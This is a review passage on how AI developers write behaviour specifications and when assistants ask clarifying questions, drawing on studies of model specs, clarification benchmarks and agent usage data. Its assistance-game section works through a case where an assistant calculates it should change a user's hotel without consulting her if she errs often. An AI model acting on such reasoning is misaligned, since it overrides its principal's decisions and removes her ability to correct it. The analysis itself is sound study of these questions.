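Later judgement can partly meet the need to treat similar cases alike, because judges can follow their earlier decisions. But asking a person about each case isn't enough by itself. If one reviewer lets a student have help with a one-sided essay and another refuses the next student, the second student has a fair complaint. The reviewers need either a rule detailed enough that they apply it the same way or a record of past decisions that binds them. Even with such a record, the person whose case comes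 first learns the rule only when the verdict is given.

### The documents of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root-level rules, which mostly forbid contributing to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the models, then users' requests. Guidelines rank last, and a user can override them without mentioning them. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate also lifts the guideline against swearing.

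Even the root-level rules leave much to judgement. The model must keep its actions "proportionate" and avoid bad surprises, and no list could settle in advance what is proportionate in every task. OpenAI gives the model considerations to weigh, such as whether an action is reversible, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses.

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing so much down. One is that explicit rules make up for what models can't reliably work out, though the company expects to need rules less for this purpose as models improve. For example, it used to tell models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do so in training. Another reason is that people disagree about what "helpful and safe" means, and even a very capable model can't determine which trade-off to make through intelligence alone. If that phrase were the only rule,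 the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no specific rules to debate.

OpenAI revises the Model Spec when the public or its own staff find confusing passages or bad behaviour, and when its policies or products change. It made a major update in February 2025, partly in response to outside feedback. It treats a mismatch between the text and a model's behaviour as a serious bug, which it fixes by changing one or the other. Changing the text is sometimes right, because the behaviour may expose a bad rule. But a company that rewrites a rule to fit what its model already does removes the standard the public could have used to criticise it, so it matters that outsiders can compare the versions.

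Anthropic's early constitution was a list of principles. *How to specify an alignment target* notes that some of them drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, a model criticised responses using a principle picked at random, then compared pairs of responses in the same way. Random selection gives no principle priority, so when two principles conflict, the result can depend on which one is picked.

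The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, by contrast, explains the company's reasons at length and relies mainly on the model's judgement. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. These can't conflict with each other, because the model can satisfy all of them by refusing. Anthropic reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. It expects to revise the document as its understanding improves.

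### Testing the text with hard cases

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. Ruth's overfull plan would have passed verification even though her list, which served as the specification, would have failed validation.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the models' responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts were mostly simple and everyday, and none involved agents using tools, so we can't infer from these scores how reliably models stay within a scope of autonomy.

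The grader read the whole Model Spec and a short rubric for each conversation. In one conversation, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies, which follows from the rule that developers outrank users. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but that the grader was more accurate when it also had the rubrics. So even a fairly clear text worked better when someone had already applied it to the case.

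Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the specifications themselves. They started from more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

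Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and used 1.5 as the threshold for high disagreement. If six models' responses scored 5 and the other six scored 1, the standard deviation would be 2. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

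These totals are weak evidence of gaps in any one document, because the companies train their models on different rules and may have wanted different behaviour. The comparison among five OpenAI models is more useful. Three models from different companies graded the responses against the Model Spec. By majority vote, they found fault with all five responses to 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and to 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed.

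When five models respond differently and the graders fault every response, the specification may not permit any answer. For some requests that had both a legitimate research use and a possible harmful one, refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering broke safety rules. But the models may also share a fault from training, so unanimous failure doesn't prove that the specification contradicts itself. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

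The graders' disagreements are more direct evidence of ambiguity, because all three were given the same text and the same response. Any two agreed on 68 to 77% of verdicts, but some of that agreement could be chance. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and o3 flagged 35.5%, so random verdicts at those rates would match about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for the three graders.

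One disputed response was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disputes they checked came from different interpretations, not oversights. A more careful grader couldn't have settled this dispute, because the text doesn't determine whether an omission the user requested counts as an inaccuracy.

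When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The graders passed every response. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of detail in the Model Spec. OpenAI could reasonably leave the wording of a refusal open, but whether someone in danger gets any practical help seems important enough to need a rule.

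*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when the text doesn't settle which principle should prevail, the annotators and algorithms that rank outputs in training have to choose, which gives them considerable discretion. Users may never learn what they chose.

### Completing rules with decided cases

Courts deal with this problem by publishing their decisions and following them in later cases. OpenAI compares its task to the relation between a written constitution and the rulings that supplement it. The examples in the Model Spec work a little like rulings. In one, the model helps with a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification.

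Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They argue that this contradicts the tobacco example, since both requests involve a public health controversy. But a business plan for a legal company needn't contain anything false, while the essay would have to argue for a false conclusion. Someone therefore has to decide which similarities matter before a precedent can settle a new case.

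He and colleagues note that AI training largely lacks an equivalent of binding precedent, but they tested two other methods borrowed from law. One rewrites ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement about them, much as a government agency issues regulations to clarify a statute. The other gives the interpreters instructions for reading a rule, as legal canons do for judges. Both methods made a panel's verdicts significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

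Consistency is worth having, but a consistent rule can still be wrong. A rule to refuse every request would produce perfect agreement but make the assistant useless. If developers rewrite a rule only to reduce disagreement, they may settle a hard question in whichever way is easiest to state. In the home-school case, "never omit an established theory" and "always follow the parent's choice of topics" would each end the dispute, so someone still has to choose between them.

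*How to specify an alignment target* describes Jan Leike's proposal for having the public make such choices. Small groups of randomly selected people would study a question about values with help from AI, discuss it and reach a decision. Developers would train a model on these discussions and use it to simulate new ones, which could cover millions of questions. The groups could meet again as people's views changed. A simulated verdict would be only a prediction of what such a group would decide, so it would carry less authority than a real decision, particularly on questions unlike any the groups had discussed.

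### Norms for a role

All these methods need some view of what the rules are for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than simply trying to satisfy one person's preferences or everyone's added together. A narrow tool would follow the norms of its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

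One of their reasons is that preferences change and vary with context, so it is unclear which ones the system should satisfy. Bob and the conspiracy theories are an example. A norm against misleading users forbids what the system did, without requiring a choice between his earlier and later preferences. Role norms also give a say to people who never use the system, such as Ruth's father and the hotel owner.

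Norms are incomplete too. Hart argued that all general rules have an "open texture", meaning that it is unclear how they apply in some cases, and "A good assistant respects the user's time" is such a rule. Travel agents can draw on long-standing customs, but general AI assistants are new, and people disagree about what they should do. When about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for an Anthropic constitution, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it shouldn't be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

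Negotiation can make the wording vaguer. As He and colleagues note, legislators find it easier to agree on an ambiguous law, because each can support it under a different reading. Stakeholders might likewise agree that an assistant must be "fair" because the word leaves their dispute unresolved. At present, AI companies mostly choose the rules themselves, with some public consultation.

These are good reasons not to expect a complete code from role norms, but incomplete norms can still be useful. People can agree that an assistant must not spend money without permission or take secret commissions from hotels, even if they want very different holidays. The norms also require a travel assistant to find out how full Ruth wants her days to be, though they can't specify how full that is.

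## When should a system ask, show a draft or go ahead?

A travel assistant can find out how full Ruth wants her days by asking her, by showing her a sample day, or by planning the week and waiting for complaints. Questions and drafts take her time, but a wrong guess may waste more of it. Decision theorists weigh this trade-off by calculating the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out on average if the decision-maker learns something first.

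### What a question is worth

Suppose a user asks for a report on flood risk but doesn't say who will read it. The system thinks there is a 60% chance that the readers are experts and a 40% chance that they are lay people. The right version is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 2. If the system guesses, it should write for experts, and the report is worth on average

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

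If the system knew who the readers were, the report would always be worth 10, so that information adds 3.2. Asking the user is worthwhile if she knows the answer, because she ends up with 9 after subtracting 1 for her time and annoyance. If she doesn't know, the system still has to guess, and she ends up with 5.8.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as

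V(a | h) = E[max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max_y E[U(y) | h].

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, and U(y) is the value of an output y to the user. The first term is the average value of the best output the system could choose after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of the best output it could choose without asking. For the flood report, V is 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. A question has no value if no answer would change the output. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the system should ask about the table before it asks about the food.

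The system could also write two short drafts, one for each audience. If reading them costs the user 2 and settles the matter, she ends up with 8. The best move therefore depends on why the request didn't mention the readers:

| Why the request is incomplete | Guess | Ask, then guess if she can't say | Show two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated: she knows and can say | 6.8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tacit: she can't say but recognises the right version | 6.8 | 5.8 | 8 |
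| Unformed: she hasn't decided | 6.8 | 5.8 | 8 if the drafts settle it, 4.8 if not |

The last row is less reliable than the others. If the user hasn't yet formed a standard, the 60% is a prediction of what she will come to want, which the drafts may influence. The 8 then measures her satisfaction with a decision that the drafts helped her make.

The system usually doesn't know which row applies, but it can ask first and show drafts only if the user can't answer. If she can answer with probability q, this yields 9q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 2q on average, which is better than showing the drafts straight away when q is above one half. An assistant should therefore ask Ruth about her budget, which she surely knows, and show her sample days to find out what pace she prefers.

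Guessing becomes sensible when the system is confident or mistakes are cheap. In the flood example, it beats a question the user can certainly answer once the system is more than 87.5% sure of the readers. But if the wrong version would cost the user 50, for instance because it goes straight to the public, guessing yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14. The system would then have to be over 98% sure before guessing beat asking. (Some steps also need the user's permission, however confident the system is.)

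### Assistance games

A system that maximises a fixed reward function has no reason to make these calculations, because it has nothing to learn about its goal. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a system both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with probabilities over the possible reward functions and updates them based on what the person does and says. It can also ask questions, and has a reason to do so whenever the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

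The same reasoning gives the system a reason to let people stop it. Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering a different hotel. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Making the change is worth 6 − 2 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant proposes the change and Ruth blocks it whenever it would be bad for her, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the value of the action,

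E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to a person who always decides correctly. The right side is the best the system can do alone. If the system is already certain whether the action is good, the two sides are equal and the system gains nothing by deferring.

This result depends on what the model assumes about the person. If Ruth makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 8e. If she errs more than a quarter of the time, the assistant calculates that it does better by changing the hotel without consulting her. The assistant also needs a correct model of how her behaviour reflects what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it can't get one from her behaviour alone.

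In the basic game, the person also knows her reward function from the start, and it never changes. That fits unstated requirements well, and it can fit tacit standards if the system learns from her choices as well as her answers. But if Ruth's view of the trip changes after she sees a draft, the system can only treat one of her reactions as a mistake or decide that she wanted the later thing all along. Researchers can extend the game to let preferences change, but then they have to say which preferences the system should serve, and Carroll and colleagues found no satisfactory answer.

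### Experiments with people

Questions written by a language model can work better than asking people to describe what they want. Li and colleagues tested this with 388 participants in three areas: recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and checking email addresses. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for them to judge. Li and colleagues call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). All participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their verdicts from what they had written or answered.

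The questioning methods did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in all three areas, though the difference in the bread task could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less demanding. Each method had only 20 to 30 people in each area, too few to rank the kinds of question reliably.

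Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed people's preferences. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a paragraph. This rules out a large shift in one direction, such as the stricter ratings that Popowski and colleagues saw after their interviews. But the shares would also stay the same if the questions had made some people stricter and others more lenient.

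Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions, which GPT-4 had not been specially trained to do. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. Another model played the user and used the full description to answer Qwen3-8B's questions. Qwen3-8B earned reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description.

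When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better. But trained assistants that could decide how many questions to ask tended to ask too few, and they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

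The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. Despite asking fewer questions, the trained assistant produced images that were closer to the photograph, and a round took about a minute and a half less.

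The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so participants read and wrote a total of 267 words per round instead of 195. The number of questions is a poor measure of the user's effort, and a system that tries only to minimise that number may ask several things at once.

### Vague requests to coding agents

A coding agent can waste hours of work on a wrong assumption, so asking a question should help it more than it would help an image generator. But earlier agents rarely asked. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, to leave out important details. A language model with the full description played the user. None of the six agents asked for the missing details unless the researchers told them to interact.

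When the researchers required the agents to interact, every agent solved significantly more problems, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Agents also had trouble recognizing when a request needed clarification. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling vague descriptions from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

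Newer agents still depend heavily on getting the missing details. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions before writing the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, wrote software that passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks.

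The researchers compared two of the cheaper models under three conditions:

| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed about 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. An agent could still fall short by not asking about a requirement or by misunderstanding the reply. To measure understanding separately, the researchers quizzed a copy of each agent after the conversation. The nine models got wrong 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the initial request left out and the client then fully explained. So most of the shortfall probably came from details the agents never fully obtained or failed to build correctly.

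Agents in this test had instructions to clarify the critical details, so the results don't show how often they would have asked unprompted. The client was also simulated, so asking questions had fewer drawbacks than it would with a real person, who may get tired or be unavailable.

### What conversation costs the system

Interaction can also make the system perform worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. One was a maths problem about a boy called Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, with at most one piece in each.

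Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average. When models got all the pieces in a single list, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the drop came from spreading the information over several messages. Most of the drop was due to lower reliability. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

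Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to attempt a full answer before they had all the information. They filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on those early attempts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing a model's earlier replies from the conversation partly restored its performance on split maths problems.

The problem persists in some newer models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks and found that average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the task arrived in pieces. Two of the models are small and older, but accuracy also fell from about 93% to 63% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from about 95% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only three points on coding tasks, which the researchers suggest may be due to recent work on coding assistants. The improvement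 didn't extend to database queries.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users discuss a requirement without changing it. Two extra messages of clarification lowered average accuracy to 51.0%. When the user suggested a change and then rejected it, such as considering two bags but staying with four, accuracy fell to 47.4%. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejected change, the answer contained the rejected content. Showing drafts could cause similar errors, because a rejected draft stays in the conversation, but the experiment didn't test full drafts.

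Models can also break finished work during long conversations. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models, most of them older, wrote programs while the requirements grew over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier.

Asking can still be worthwhile despite these losses. Laban and Hayashi compare a conversation with a complete instruction, but a user who makes a vague request hasn't given one. If the system doesn't ask, it has to go ahead without the missing details, and on the freelance tasks that meant passing 6% of them instead of 49%. The losses give users a reason to state in the first message what they already know.

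They also suggest separating the conversation from the work. A system could ask its questions, write one consolidated request for the user to check, and start afresh from that. GPT-4o scored 59.1 on four tasks when the instruction was split across messages, and 76.6 when a last message repeated all the information. Given the same pieces as a single list, with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9, close to the 93.0 it scored with the complete instruction. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75 to 100% of the lost performance on split maths problems.

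### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This roughly fits the value-of-information approach, since complex tasks leave more room for wrong guesses with serious consequences. But the data don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments or needed to ask at all.

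Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks something or is stopped.) Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for less experienced users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This does little harm when mistakes are easy to reverse, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

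| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct it or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
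| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent most often stopped to offer options, which is closer to showing drafts than to asking an open question. Users rarely interrupted to change the requirements, but they may have changed their minds more often than this suggests. Turns were short enough that most users could wait for the agent to finish and put the change in their next message, which wouldn't count as an interruption.

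Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Both reports relied on Claude to classify the conversations. They also describe only one company's product, so other agents and kinds of work may show different patterns.

### What simulated users can't test

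Most experiments on asking simulated the user with a language model, because training and testing need thousands of conversations. The simulated user usually has a complete list of requirements and answers from it. This is a good test of whether a system can find unstated requirements, but it can't test tacit standards, because everything on the list is already in words.

It also can't test cases where people haven't yet formed their standards. The simulated freelance clients kept the same requirements throughout, and the researchers left out design work that was hard to assess objectively, where clients seem most likely to decide what they want by looking at a draft. Chen and colleagues did include users who changed their minds, but the script set each change in advance, so nothing the model showed or asked could cause or prevent one.

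Some simulations come closer. The simulated shoppers in *AcCoRD* reveal certain preferences only when the assistant mentions a relevant feature, but those preferences are listed from the start. Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people on personal questions. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with invented biographies, it imitated human answers well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on whether stealing bread is acceptable.

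Studies with real people have the same problem if the task gives them a fixed target. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that their participants could look at the target photograph throughout, whereas people who delegate work often have uncertain or changing preferences.

This affects what systems learn as well as how researchers score them. An assistant rewarded only for recovering a simulated user's hidden list of preferences gets no reward for showing a draft that would help a real person decide what they want. It also isn't penalized for asking leading questions, because the simulated user's preferences can't change.
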